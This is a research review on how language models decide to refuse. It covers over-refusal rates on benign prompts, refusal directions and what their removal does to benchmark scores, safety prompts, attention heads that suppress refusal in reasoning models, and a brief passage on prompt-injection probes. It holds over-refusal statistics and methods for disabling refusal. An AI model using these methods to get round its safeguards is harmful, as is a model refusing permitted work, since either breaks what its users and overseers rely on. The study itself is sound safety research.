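Over-refusal persists at moderate rates in recent XSTest results. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested a model immediately after training it to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests. The model refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76.0% of its unsafe ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found that Falcon-Mamba 7B refused 12% of the safe prompts. XSTest may be fairly easy for the newest models, so a low refusal rate on its safe prompts is weak evidence that a model no longer refuses harmless requests because of alarming words.

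Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count refusals differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier is the wrong tool for counting them, because a refusal to explain how to stop a Python process is safe text, so the study searches for typical refusal phrases instead. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* uses GPT-4o as a judge, and the refusals it counts include polite explanations that redirect the user, even if they contain no stock phrase.

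### Does detection misfire, or does refusal fire without it?

A false alarm could have two internal causes. The model might represent the Python question as harmful, which triggers refusal as usual, or something else might raise the refusal signal even though the model represents the question as harmless.

The second cause clearly occurs. Zhao and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately and found that harmless instructions that models refused had low harm scores but high refusal scores. What raises the refusal signal in these cases?

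The wording of a prompt may cause the gating to go wrong. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) scores every word in a model's vocabulary by how far it shifts the model along a refusal direction, then checks the ranking against the model's behaviour. The method adds one word and leaves the rest of the request unchanged, so a large shift probably reflects the word more than the user's purpose.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests how harmless wording could acquire this effect. Suppose a training example pairs the request "Write a step-by-step guide to stealing a car" with a refusal. Most of the request is harmless, including "Write a step-by-step guide to". The example doesn't mark which part justified the refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusing with the harmless part too. The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers, and used GPT-4o to extract them from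 harmful training examples.

Benign queries that the models refused were closer to these triggers in activation space than those they answered. This supports the explanation, but it is only a correlation. A query could be close to a trigger because it activates harm detection, because it activates the refusal signal directly, or because it has similar wording.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* examines cases where Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refuses a legitimate task on sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". At layer 12, prompts cluster mainly by task. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for better-separated clusters, is 0.45 for the tasks. Within a task, the separation between refused and answered prompts peaks at a later layer, at only 0.17. Benign prompts that the model refused are still inside their task's cluster, near the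 benign prompts it answered rather than the harmful prompts it refused.

If the model had fully mistaken these prompts for harmful requests, we might expect them to move towards the harmful ones. They moved only slightly, which fits the explanation that they were already close to the threshold and needed only a slight push. However, clusters reflect the largest differences between prompts, so a small movement along a direction that matters for refusal might hardly change the clusters.

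The study also compares two directions at each layer:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{benign, answered}}, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{benign, refused}} - \mu_{\text{benign, answered}}.$$

At layer 17, the cosine similarity between $v$ and $r$ was 0.41. It would be 1 if false alarms were just weaker versions of correct refusals, because $v$ would then be shorter than $r$ but point the same way. The positive value means that mistakenly refused prompts do score higher along the general refusal direction than answered ones, but most of the difference between them lies in other directions.

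The number 0.41 is hard to interpret further. Both directions come from subtracting the same average, which tends to make them similar even if the two groups of refused prompts have little in common. But the harmful and benign prompts also differ in topic and task, which could make the directions less similar than the underlying refusal signals are.

Interventions give somewhat stronger evidence that mistaken refusals depend on more than the general refusal direction. Weakening this direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. Task-specific corrections eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

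Harm detection can also partly misfire. In *From Detection to Refusal*, the detection heads of Guanaco and Qwen3 were more active on OR-Bench prompts than on neutral ones, though much less active than on harmful prompts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low harm scores that Zhao and colleagues found, because they measured harm at the last token of the instruction. By then, the model may have used "Python process" to interpret "kill" as harmless. But an attention head that attends directly to "kill" could still carry a danger signal to the position where the answer begins. Measuring harm at both positions in the same prompt would test this explanation.

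### Safety prompts push harmless queries too

Developers can also cause false alarms with a safety prompt, standing instructions to avoid harmful content. An early study of this effect, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, examined whether safety prompts help models recognise harm or make them more likely to refuse regardless of the query.

The researchers tested eight chat models with 7 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions. They removed any harmless question that GPT-3.5 refused and checked the rest by hand, so the remaining questions were clearly harmless, such as how to dispose of recyclable materials. They then added one of three safety prompts and sampled 20 replies to each question.

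The table gives the percentage of harmless questions that drew refusals from five of the models.

| Model | No safety prompt | Llama 2's prompt | Mistral's prompt | Shortened Llama 2 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 4 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 6 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Orca 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 2 Chat complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so adding its official prompt had no benefit on this test, but it did raise false refusals from 4% to 21%. In Orca 2, by contrast, the same prompt reduced compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2%.

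To see what had changed internally, the researchers plotted the last input token's top-layer activations in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably improve the separation. The safety prompts moved both harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, generally towards the region where models refuse, though the movement towards refusal was clearer for harmful questions.

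A safety prompt seems mainly to increase $b$ in the inequality $b + d - k > \theta$ from the previous section, where $b$ is the push that is present whatever the user asks. This would explain why the false alarms occurred mostly in models that already refused a few harmless questions, since those models were already closer to the threshold $\theta$. But the plots can't rule out a change in harm detection at an earlier layer, because they show the top layer, where the model is about to choose its next word.

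The push can vary by query. The researchers replaced the words of the safety prompt with trainable vectors, which they adjusted to move harmful queries towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. When they started from Llama 2's prompt, compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and general performance didn't drop.

### Harm that models recognise when asked

Models can also miss harm when the task is innocent but the material they are given is harmful. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, published in March 2026, tested nine models using 1,357 harmful passages and nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising a text. An automated moderation system judged whether each reply was harmful.

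Translation led to harmful replies in 51% of cases on average, and in 96% for Qwen3. The rate was 40% for summaries but only 7% when models used the passage as a topic for new posts. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Across all nine tasks, the rate of harmful replies was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Gemini 3 Pro, but 4% for the much older Llama 3.

To find the cause, the researchers asked six of the older models to translate 94 hateful passages with three different prompts. One prompt only asked for the translation, another told the model to skip any safety check, and the third told it to check the material first. The check nearly eliminated harmful replies from five of the models, but it only reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 100% to 28%.

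Telling the models to skip the check made little difference to five of them, perhaps because they weren't doing much checking to begin with. But GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose by 23 percentage points, so it had probably been acting on some assessment of the material without being asked.

When models did state a judgement of the passage, it matched their decision to translate or refuse in more than 93.5% of cases. The researchers infer that models often process harmful material without detecting that it is harmful.

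The replies alone can't confirm this. Asking for a safety check also suggests that the user would accept a refusal, and a written verdict becomes part of the text that the model continues. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that the cause matters in practice. If the model's representation of harm is degraded, it needs more or better safety data, but if the representation is intact and later stages fail to use it, the repair should target those stages.

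Training data could explain either failure. The researchers read 500 examples from a large public dataset of human preferences and found none that resembled translating harmful material. Models may have learned to judge whether a task is acceptable without learning to judge the text that comes with it.

What counts as a miss also depends on the developer's policy. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* treats a refusal to translate the question "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" as a false alarm. The March 2026 study would count a translation of harmful instructions as a failure. A question reveals less than detailed instructions do, but there is no obvious point between them at which refusal becomes the correct response. A model that refused more translations might look worse in the first study and better in the second, even if its ability to detect harm had not changed.

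### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives researchers many more tokens at which to look for harm or refusal signals. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from the last layer whether a model would refuse. For the activation vector $h_j$ at token $j$, its refusal score is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w \cdot h_j + c),$$

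where $w$ and $c$ are learned and $\sigma$ here turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers calculated this score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

In poorly aligned models, the score on harmful prompts rose gradually during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same level as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, which close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refuse more reliably, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

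The cliff didn't appear on benign prompts, although the closing tokens are the same. This is weak evidence that the model suppresses refusal specifically when a request is harmful, because a benign prompt that already has a low score has little room to fall. Well-aligned models are a better comparison, because their scores had room to drop but mostly didn't.

The plateau may also not represent an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary replies from another, so it could partly be detecting harmful subject matter. If so, the plateau would show that the model still represents the harm while it reasons, and the cliff would show that this information isn't reaching the answer. In either case, the failure happens late, after something related to harm has become active.

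The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads whose outputs lower the refusal score at the closing tokens. When they switched off 3% of the heads, the share of harmful replies fell below 10%. Switching off heads could also have garbled some replies, which would then count as harmless. The researchers kept the number of disabled heads low to avoid this, and the result at least fits their view that these heads suppress refusal.

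Further training on relatively few examples also fixed much of the problem. Yin and colleagues selected the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, with the largest drop from plateau to final score. Training on these reduced harmful replies from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. We would expect this if the models already recognised harm and only needed to act on it. However, the main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it can't show how much the selection helped.

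Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that some internal signals of harm persist in ordinary chat models too, even when adversarial prompts prevent a refusal.

### Gates that engineers add

Researchers have also built explicit gates, in which a detector reads a model's activations and decides whether to add a push towards refusal. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors. A behaviour vector $v$ produces refusals, and a condition vector $c$ determines when to apply it:

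$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos(h,\ \text{proj}_c\, h).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $\text{proj}_c\, h$ is the part of $h$ along $c$. The function $f$ is 1 if $s$ is on the chosen side of a threshold; otherwise it is 0 and the model runs unchanged.

The researchers obtained $c$ from 4,050 harmful prompts, each paired with a benign instruction from Alpaca. They then ran a search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the gate should fire above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best gate checked layer 7 and fired when $s$ was *below* 0.048.

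That detail is relevant to dormancy because $s$, apart from a nonlinear adjustment, is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$. Harmful prompts therefore had *less* activity along the condition vector than harmless ones, at least relative to the size of $h$. A gate can evidently work well with a signal that is stronger on benign prompts, as long as the threshold separates the two groups.

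Lee and colleagues tested the gate on 450 harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives refusal rates before and after they added the gate.

| Model | Harmless, before | Harmless, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 45.8% | 90.7% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 5.2% | 6.0% | 53.1% | 86.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 1.0% | 2.4% | 19.3% | 83.3% |

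The gate added a net 11, 4 and 7 refusals among the 500 harmless prompts. It may have fired slightly more often, because it could also fire on prompts that the model already refused, or fire without changing the reply. The harmless prompts came from the same collection that the researchers used to build the gate, and most were plain instructions. These counts therefore don't show how the gate would treat harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

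Bosco and Srinivasan tested their gate for Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model without attention, on harder benign prompts. A linear probe estimates the probability of harm once, from the prompt, and if it exceeds a threshold, the gate adds a refusal direction throughout the reply. The gate doesn't check again at each new token, because the probe would also classify the text after a flagged prompt as harmful and keep triggering the gate.

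Bosco and Srinivasan found that the detector never fired on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and TruthfulQA. On safe XSTest prompts, the model refused 12.0% with the gated push toward refusal, the same as with no push. When they applied the push to every prompt regardless of the detector, the model refused 86.0%, so the selectivity comes from the detector.

The XSTest result is less impressive than it looks because the detector's training included prompts of the same kind. An earlier version relied on superficial cues, firing on 78% of benign prompts written in templates used for adversarial requests until the researchers added such examples to its training. When they left the most difficult XSTest category out of training, the detector ranked a harmful prompt from that category above a benign one only 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

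On the hard subset of OR-Bench, which was new to the detector, the detector fired on 21% of the benign prompts, and the gated model refused 46.3%. A simpler system that returned a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired refused 47.5%. Flagged prompts account for 21 percentage points of that, so the other 26.5 must come from prompts that the detector passed and Falcon-Mamba refused on its own.

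## Does benign behaviour change when refusal components are removed?

If removing a component changes a model's answers to benign prompts, the component must have been active on them. If the answers don't change, the component may still have been active without affecting them, so removal experiments can't prove that a component is dormant.

Testing benign behaviour also helps to rule out general damage. When He and colleagues amplified a randomly chosen feature in Qwen3-4B, its refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 68.5% to 2.3%, which they attribute to indiscriminate disruption of the model. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a garbled reply would not have counted as a refusal. A drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence that an experiment specifically affected refusal components, unless the model still behaves normally on other tasks.

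### Three small losses and one large one

Siu and colleagues tested four models before and after removing the refusal direction in two ways. Full removal covered every attention and MLP block before the layer where they read the direction. Sparse removal covered only the blocks they had identified as part of the refusal mechanism, and only about half of the coordinates in each block's output. Both methods made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

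The table shows the effect on MMLU, the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher is worse.

| Model | MMLU before | Change, full / sparse | GSM8K before | Change, full / sparse | Perplexity before | Change, full / sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | −1.5 / −0.6 | 46.3% | −1.6 / −3.0 | 10.83 | +0.27 / +0.23 |
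| Qwen3-4B | 75.5% | −0.7 / −0.3 | 89.6% | +0.1 / +0.4 | 10.50 | +0.02 / −0.02 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 83.2% | −1.2 / −1.0 | 95.7% | −0.8 / −1.0 | 6.06 | +0.03 / +0.02 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 72.4% | −22.4 / −2.0 | 86.7% | −28.1 / −1.4 | 9.64 | +2.59 / +0.11 |

Full removal lowered the MMLU scores of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Their changes on GSM8K could be due to chance, since the test has only 1,319 problems. Gemma's score fell by 1.6 points, or 21 problems, and Qwen solved one more problem than before.

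Phi-4-Mini lost 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the fall from 72.4% to 49.9% removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Its perplexity rose by 27%, compared with 2.5% or less in the other models, so the damage extended beyond these two benchmarks.

This kind of damage may be hard to notice in conversation. Siu and colleagues saw no meaningful change in fluency in their example replies, including some from Phi after similar interventions. Fluent replies are therefore poor evidence that a model's other abilities are intact.

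Phi's losses on exam questions and ordinary text mean that some of its blocks write along the refusal direction while it processes benign material. But the losses don't show that those blocks are pushing towards refusal.

### Why removing refusal can damage arithmetic

Siu and colleagues conclude that, of the four refusal directions, Phi's is the most entangled with structure that the model's other abilities depend on. Concepts in a network can have overlapping directions, so the vectors that Phi uses for arithmetic might lie partly along its refusal direction. If an arithmetic vector had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the refusal direction, for example, removing that direction would remove 9% of the vector's squared length.

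The damage may also have little to do with refusal. Phi's refusal direction comes from activations at layer 14, but full removal starts at layer 0, where the same direction could carry quite different information. Sparse removal avoids most of the early blocks, leaving out 12 of the 14 attention blocks and five MLP blocks, including those at layers 0 to 3.

A third possibility is that zero is an abnormal value along this direction for Phi, as it was for the recurrent network that Marshall and colleagues tested. If Phi's activations are ordinarily far from zero along the direction, removing it fully could push them outside the range that later layers can handle, even if the direction carried no information about arithmetic.

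We can't tell from the sparse results which explanation is right, because sparse removal changes both fewer blocks and fewer coordinates. It is also a smaller intervention, so we would expect it to do less damage anyway. Removing a random direction from the same blocks would help show how much of the damage is specific to the refusal direction.

Even so, sparse removal had about 93% of the usual effect on Phi's refusals, and Phi lost less than 2 points on each test. Most of the damage from full removal therefore came from changes that weren't needed to stop Phi refusing. The parts of the network that matter most for refusal seem much closer to inert on these benchmarks than one would infer from the full-removal figures.

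### A filter that favours inert directions

Refusal directions looked more consistently inert in earlier tests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families on six benchmarks. Removing the refusal direction lowered scores by an average of 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.8 on GSM8K. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on a commonsense reasoning test.

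Part of this inertness comes from how the directions were selected. To choose a direction for each model, Arditi and colleagues removed each candidate in turn while the model processed 32 harmless instructions. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They discarded every candidate with an average divergence of 0.1 or more.

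Suppose 100 candidate directions control refusal in some model, but removing 95 of them also disrupts ordinary answers. The filter would leave the other five, and any of those would probably do well on the benchmarks. The result would show that the model has at least one fairly inert refusal direction, but not that most of its refusal directions are inert. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

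The filter can't explain all of the benchmark results, though. It is fairly lenient, since two equally likely first words could shift to 70% and 30% without reaching the cutoff. It also checks only the start of 32 replies, while the benchmarks contain thousands of questions. Among the selected directions, the divergence doesn't predict the losses well. Llama 2 13B had the highest divergence, 0.092, and lost nothing on MMLU, while Qwen 7B had a divergence of 0.069 and the largest loss on GSM8K.

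Siu and colleagues don't describe filtering out directions that affect harmless prompts. They chose the layer where removing the direction had the greatest effect on refusal, which may partly explain why Phi's losses are so much larger than any in the 2024 results. But Phi wasn't among the thirteen earlier models, so the difference could also come from the model itself. They also used harmful prompts to select the sparse set of blocks. The small benchmark losses from removing those blocks are therefore a fairer test of whether refusal components are inert on benign prompts than results for a direction chosen partly for having little effect on such prompts.

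### What exam scores miss

Scores did fall consistently on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, including conspiracy theories and stereotypes. All thirteen of Arditi and colleagues' models scored lower after removal, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all thirteen falling would have been about 1 in 8,000.

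In one example, Llama 3 8B was asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified model replied that the government doesn't lie about this and that no conclusive evidence shows UFOs are alien ships. Without the refusal direction, the model called this "the eternal question" and listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Neither version refused, so in this case the direction affected the content of an answer the model was willing to give.

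The modified models kept some of this caution. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B without its refusal direction still explained that the Earth is roughly spherical.

Most benchmarks would miss such changes because they score only whether the final answer is correct. A model could stop advising people to see a doctor, or leave out the warning about fumes when explaining how to use bleach, and still get the same MMLU score. Siu and colleagues mention earlier work in which interventions on refusal significantly affected other safety behaviours, but they didn't measure this themselves. Chen and colleagues found neurons that are important for both safety and helpfulness, which is another reason to expect changes in ordinary replies.

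Arditi and colleagues also ran their benchmarks without the chat template. If refusal components respond partly to the chat format, as some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to, removing them was less likely to affect these scores than scores measured with the template.

Removing the refusal direction can also change how a model answers questions about refusal. Arditi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should reject. With the direction removed, the model still picked the same three harmful requests, but its reasons no longer made sense. For instance, it said it would reject a request about making a Molotov cocktail because this wasn't "a request for a creative response".

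Removal probably matters most for borderline requests, but neither study tested them separately. When choosing a direction, Arditi and colleagues even excluded harmless instructions that a model seemed likely to refuse. If a component causes a model to refuse a question about killing a Python process, removing it would produce an answer, so the component can't be inert on that prompt. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, weakening the refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals, so the direction affects responses to some benign prompts, even if users would welcome the change.

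### Components can be active and still make no difference

Removing refusal components often seems to change nothing in a model's replies to plain instructions. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave essentially indistinguishable, and sometimes identical, replies with and without the refusal direction. For example, both versions began a list of foods native to Mexico with the same descriptions of avocados and chillies.

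A more sensitive measure still showed a difference in all thirteen models. Arditi and colleagues collected each original model's replies to 100 harmless instructions, then measured how well the modified model predicted them. The prediction loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token, rose by between 0.003 and 0.068. In Llama 3 8B it rose from 0.195 to 0.213. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that increase of 0.018 per token adds up to 1.8, which makes a typical reply about six times less likely ($e^{1.8} \approx 6$).

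The loss would have stayed the same if the refusal direction had been at zero throughout these conversations. The direction was therefore active to some degree on harmless instructions in all thirteen models, although its activity could have been small or limited to a few tokens. The higher loss doesn't mean that the modified models gave worse answers, because a model predicts its own replies unusually well and almost any change to it will raise this loss.

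Siu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B also suggest that a signal can be present and have little effect. The model's MLP blocks seem to send a tonic signal on harmless prompts, yet fully removing it lowered the MMLU score by only 0.7 points and had no measurable effect on GSM8K. These scores aren't evidence against a tonic signal, because we would expect the same scores whether the signal was absent or too weak to change the answers.

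Suppose a model is about to answer a question about soup. The word "Here" has a score of 9, and "I", which would open a refusal, has a score of 4, including 2 from a refusal component. Removing the component lowers the score of "I" to 2. If these are the only two options, the probability of "I" falls from about 0.7% to 0.1%, but the reply still begins with "Here". Someone comparing only the replies would conclude that the component was inactive, even though it had raised the score of "I".

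Redundancy can also hide a block's activity, even on harmful prompts. Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a large set of blocks in each model, then restored it in one block at a time. Restoring any single block brought back almost no refusals, although some of these blocks normally contribute strongly to the refusal signal on such prompts. A block can therefore contribute to the refusal signal without changing whether the model refuses. If this happens on harmful prompts, an unchanged answer to a benign prompt after a block is removed is weak evidence that the block was inactive.

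## How could dormancy be measured properly?

None of the studies so far reports how active a refusal component is on each token across a large sample of ordinary conversations. Recording this is fairly easy in an open model. It is harder to decide what counts as activity, and on how many prompts a component must stay inactive before it can be called dormant.

### Decide what counts as activity

Research on attention heads outside AI safety offers two definitions to start from. At token position $i$, a head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors $v_j$ it reads from the current and earlier positions:

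$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\,v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j} = 1.$$

The attention weights $A_{i,j}$ must add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. According to Guo and colleagues, this is why their dormant Llama 2 head attends to a first token with a very small value vector.

Guo and colleagues demonstrated this in a one-layer model trained on strings of characters. The next character usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The model's single attention head was active at the triggers and attended to the first token everywhere else. They then replaced softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1, with a function that lets them all be zero. The model still learned the task, but the head no longer attended to the first token. Attention to the first token is therefore a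 side effect of softmax, and a head can be dormant without attending to that token.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compare this attention pattern with the size of the head's output. A head counts as inactive under the two definitions if, respectively,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_{i,0} > \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert o_i \rVert}{\text{the same average over all heads in the layer}} < \tau,$$

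where $N$ is the number of tokens, position 0 is the first token and $\tau$ is a threshold. Dividing by the layer's average matters because typical sizes vary so much with depth. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1 could be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

Output size was the best of the twelve scores at finding removable heads in 8 of 14 models, and among the best three in 13. Its threshold also varied less across datasets than the first-token threshold. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct as inactive, the first-token threshold had to be 0.077 on one benchmark, 0.109 on another and 0.265 on a third, while the output-size threshold stayed between 0.435 and 0.473.

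Output size is therefore the better starting point for refusal heads too, but researchers should also record how much of the output lies along the refusal direction. They should compare each head's output on benign prompts with its own output on harmful prompts, rather than with its neighbours' output. Otherwise, they could mistake a head whose output is always a tenth of the layer's average for a dormant one.

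The equivalent for a neuron is its activation after the nonlinearity, multiplied by the length of the vector it writes. For an expert, counting the tokens the router sends to it shows whether it ran, but not what it computed.

### Fix the component before testing it

Researchers should choose the component on one set of prompts and measure its activity on another. Frank's results show how much the choice can depend on the prompts. His proposed gate in Qwen3-8B ranked 149th of 1,152 heads by direct effect on refusal words when he used 24 pairs of questions, and 292nd when he used 120. When he ranked heads by intervention, the top three stayed the same on larger sets of prompts, but about half of those in seventh to twentieth place changed with the choice of prompts.

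Measuring dormancy on the same prompts used to select the neurons would also exaggerate it. Suppose a researcher screens 1,000 neurons that each fire on 5% of benign prompts. Each has a $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$ chance of staying silent on 32 prompts, so about 190 would look completely dormant. Almost all of those 190 would fire at least once on 300 new prompts.

New prompts should also differ in kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each probe's alarm threshold on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on ordinary coding prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) also tests its malicious-input probes only on benchmarks not used in training.

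### Use three kinds of benign prompt

Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts keep the wording and form nearly constant, so they show whether a component responds to harm or to something that usually accompanies it. Borderline requests, such as the question about killing a Python process, show which harmless cues can activate it. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how often it activates in practice. None of these tests can replace the others, since a component could be inactive on every soup recipe and still activate on half of all questions about computer security.

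*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) provides strong evidence for the value of matched prompts. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. A probe trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the attacks' harmless counterparts and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training with matched harmless examples reduced these figures to 17% and 11%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. The standard probe had evidently learned a good deal about the surrounding conversation.

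The sample of ordinary traffic should include long conversations, code and languages other than English, since most studies of refusal use short English instructions. The sample will also contain some harmful requests. Labelling every prompt to find them would take a lot of work, but researchers could check only the prompts on which the component fires.

### Record every token

Many studies read activations at one position near the start of the reply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* notes that the position it uses captures the model's commitment to a response rather than earlier features driven by the input. Measured this way, a feature that fires on the word "bomb" but returns to zero by the end of the template would count as silent.

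A stricter firing rate counts a prompt if the component is active anywhere in it. For $n$ benign prompts,

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_t |a_t(x_i)| > \tau\Big],$$

where $a_t(x_i)$ is the component's activation at token $t$ of prompt $x_i$. This rate depends heavily on length. If a component fires independently on one token in 1,000, it fires somewhere in about 1% of 10-token prompts and 39% of 500-token prompts. Researchers should therefore report the rate per token as well as per prompt, and show how the second changes with length.

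Kramár and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem. Their long test prompts combined a user's request with whole code repositories, and the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly affected the average. When the probe instead used the highest value of a moving average, it missed only 1.7%, but it fired on 13.6% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.0% of short ones. Another design based on maximum scores had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on short prompts and 82.1% on long ones.

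A measurement of dormancy would also depend on whether it uses the average or the maximum activation over tokens. Averaging makes a component that fires briefly look silent, and taking the maximum over a long enough text can make a nearly silent component look active.

### Fix the zero point

A neuron that outputs zero or an expert that doesn't run adds nothing to the residual stream, so zero clearly means the component is off. Comparing a projection onto the refusal direction with zero, or with its average on harmless prompts, can't show whether the refusal signal is off.

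Researchers could instead find the zero point from the model's behaviour. They could lower the signal on benign prompts in small steps and track Liu and colleagues' refusal score, which compares words that open refusals with words that open ordinary answers. If the score falls with each step, the signal was contributing to refusal at its normal level. If the score stays flat, either the signal was already at its floor or small changes in it don't affect later layers. This wouldn't work in every model, because some stop producing sensible text when the signal is far from its usual range.

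Whatever the reference point $v_0$, researchers should choose it before they see the test results.

### Report the whole distribution

Two other measures are useful alongside the firing rate. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt produces more activity than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(a^+ > a^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a^+ = a^-).$$

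It is 0.5 for a component that carries no information about harm and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. The ratio of benign to harmful activity compares their average sizes:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } |a - v_0| \text{ on benign prompts}}{\text{mean of } |a - v_0| \text{ on harmful prompts}}.$$

The absolute values stop positive and negative activity from cancelling out. The table shows all three measures for four invented components, with $v_0$ and the firing threshold both set to zero.

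| Activity on benign prompts | Activity on harmful prompts | Benign firing rate | AUC | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Always 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 on one prompt in 100, otherwise 0 | Always 1 | 1% | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.01 | Always 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Always 4 | Always 5 | 100% | 1 | 0.8 |

AUC is almost useless for measuring dormancy because it gives a perfect score both to a component that is silent on benign prompts and to one that reaches 80% of its harmful level on all of them. $R$ distinguishes those two, but it can give the same value to a component that occasionally fires at full strength and to one that is always faintly active. Occasional full-strength firing could cause over-refusals, whereas faint activity probably wouldn't. Plotting every prompt's activity, or at least reporting the highest 1% and 0.1% of benign values, would show the difference.

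AUC can also stay almost the same when benign activity changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept a probe and its alarm threshold fixed while the underlying model received benign updates. The false-positive rate changed, but the AUC hardly did. Resetting the threshold with benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A component's firing rate likewise applies only to one model version and one threshold, so researchers should report both.

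### How many silent prompts are enough?

Suppose a component doesn't fire on any of 300 benign prompts. If its true firing rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a component doesn't fire on any of 300 benign prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that it fires on no more than about 1% of benign prompts. For $n$ prompts without a firing, the upper bound is approximately $3/n$. The calculation assumes that the prompts are an independent random sample of the traffic we care about, so 300 rewordings of ten questions would be much weaker evidence.

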